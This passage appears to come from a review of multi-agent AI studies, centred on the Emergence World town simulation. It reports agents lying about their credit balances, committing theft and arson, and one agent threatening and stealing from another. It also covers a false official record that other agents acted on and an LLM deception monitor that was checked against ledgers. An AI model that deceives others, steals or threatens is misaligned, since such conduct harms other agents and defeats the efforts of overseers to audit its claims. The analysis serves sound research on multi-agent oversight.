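Long runs without human participants are rarer. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. They could write blogs, post on a public billboard, and change the town's rules with 70% of the vote. The researchers set up five towns with identical roles and rules. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

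Each agent had three kinds of memory. Software wrote the episodic memory, recording events, actions and conversations with their times. The agents wrote diaries summarising their experience. A third store held each agent's relationships, including how much it trusted every other agent and their recent dealings. This store is close to the track record that the argument for persistent identity relies on, but the researchers ran no town without the store, so its effect is unknown.

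All ten agents survived in both the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town and the Gemini 3 Flash town, but the Gemini town had constant theft, arson and fighting, while the Claude town had no crimes. Every agent in the Grok 4.1 Fast town died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents also all died, and they never voted. Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived.

Akkil and colleagues call the outcome of the Gemini town "shared hallucination with sustained conflict", meaning that the agents kept up elaborate stories that didn't match the state of the town. They assigned this label by judgement, without counting false claims, so it is not firm evidence of collective hallucination. All ten agents also ran on the same model and could have invented similar stories separately. The labels are also rough. The GPT-5-mini town's label requires an intact population, although all ten of its agents had died.

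The researchers checked for lies much more carefully. A language model read all 70,489 actions and flagged possible deception, and the researchers compared each flag with the town's records of payments, votes and actions.

| Town | Flagged | Confirmed | Announced experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
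| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In most of the confirmed cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, although the ledger showed that it had some. The Claude town, which had no crimes, had the most confirmed lies. Some false alarms were truthful reports of a theft or a fire that the model misclassified as fabrications. If a company used such a classifier to update its agents' reputations, it could penalise the agents that report problems.

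The ledger settled these cases because it recorded the payments the claims were about. With only the messages, the auditors would have had only the agents' conflicting accounts. The study counts lies but not how many agents believed them, so it doesn't measure how far false claims spread.

Agents in the mixed town clearly acted on one false belief. They proposed creating a new agent called Lux, and the town hall's records marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing for its arrival, adopting a welcome procedure and publishing a letter to the newcomer. An administrator agent maintains the town hall's records, so the false entry was in the town's most official source. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar episode in the AI Village, where belief in an invented contact list spread from agent to agent through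 shared files.

An agent's behaviour also changed with the agents around it. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in a town of their own, but 0.4% in the mixed town. A Claude agent called Kade committed no crimes among other Claude agents. In the mixed town, after a Gemini agent had burned down its home twice, Kade threatened that agent once and stole from it twice. An agent's track record in one organisation may therefore not predict its conduct in another, even with the same model and role. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times with broadly similar outcomes, but they report figures from only one run of each and warn against using them to rank models.

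### The systems side by side

| | Agensh | Vulnerability search | Game building | *Agents of Chaos* | Emergence World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 to 1,024 | 45 | 10 to 80 | 6 | 10 per town |
| Length | 6 hours | 27 million tokens | 12 hours | 2 weeks | 15 days |
| Identity | Numbered name | Separate machines | Separate machines | Names, chat and email accounts | Names, roles and relationships |
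| Channels | Team chat, direct messages, board | Forum | Forum | Chat servers and email | Speech, messages, billboard, blogs |
| Memory | Append-only board, code history | Forum posts | Forum posts, code history | Files the agents can edit | Event record, diaries, relationships |
| Checks | Comparison with the original program, voluntary reviews | Peer review and an arbiter | Merging | None built in | Votes, review of new tools |
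| Main measure | Tests passed | New, valid vulnerabilities | Merged changes, shared files | Documented failures | Survival, crimes, confirmed lies |
| Measure of error spread | None | None | None | Single cases | One label, single cases |
| What else could explain the results | Up to 800 times the agent time | Four times the tokens, wider search | The model | Deliberate attacks, different models | The model |

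In the game-building groups and in Emergence World, the researchers ran different models under the same arrangements, so the results are good evidence that the model matters a great deal. The results don't show whether names, memory or a shared record had any effect, because every group had them.

Agensh kept the model fixed and changed the number of agents, which also changed the amount of computation. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every arrangement about the same reasoning budget, but their agents had no lasting identities or permanent record, so the study could not test the effect of either. Waites's writing system had strictly separated checkers, but Waites did not compare it with a single agent working on the same projects.

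Cursor, a company that sells programming software, ran the test that comes closest to changing the organisation while keeping the model the same. It had an old and a new version of its agent swarm rebuild the database program SQLite. With Grok 4.5, the new version scored 80% in four hours. The old version began to spiral, and Cursor had to pause it before the second hour. In the new design, planning agents split the goal into smaller pieces and hand them to worker agents. Cursor also tried different combinations of models for the two roles and got similar quality from all of them, at very different costs. This is the company's own account of its product, and it compares two complete designs, so the improvement can't be traced to any single feature.
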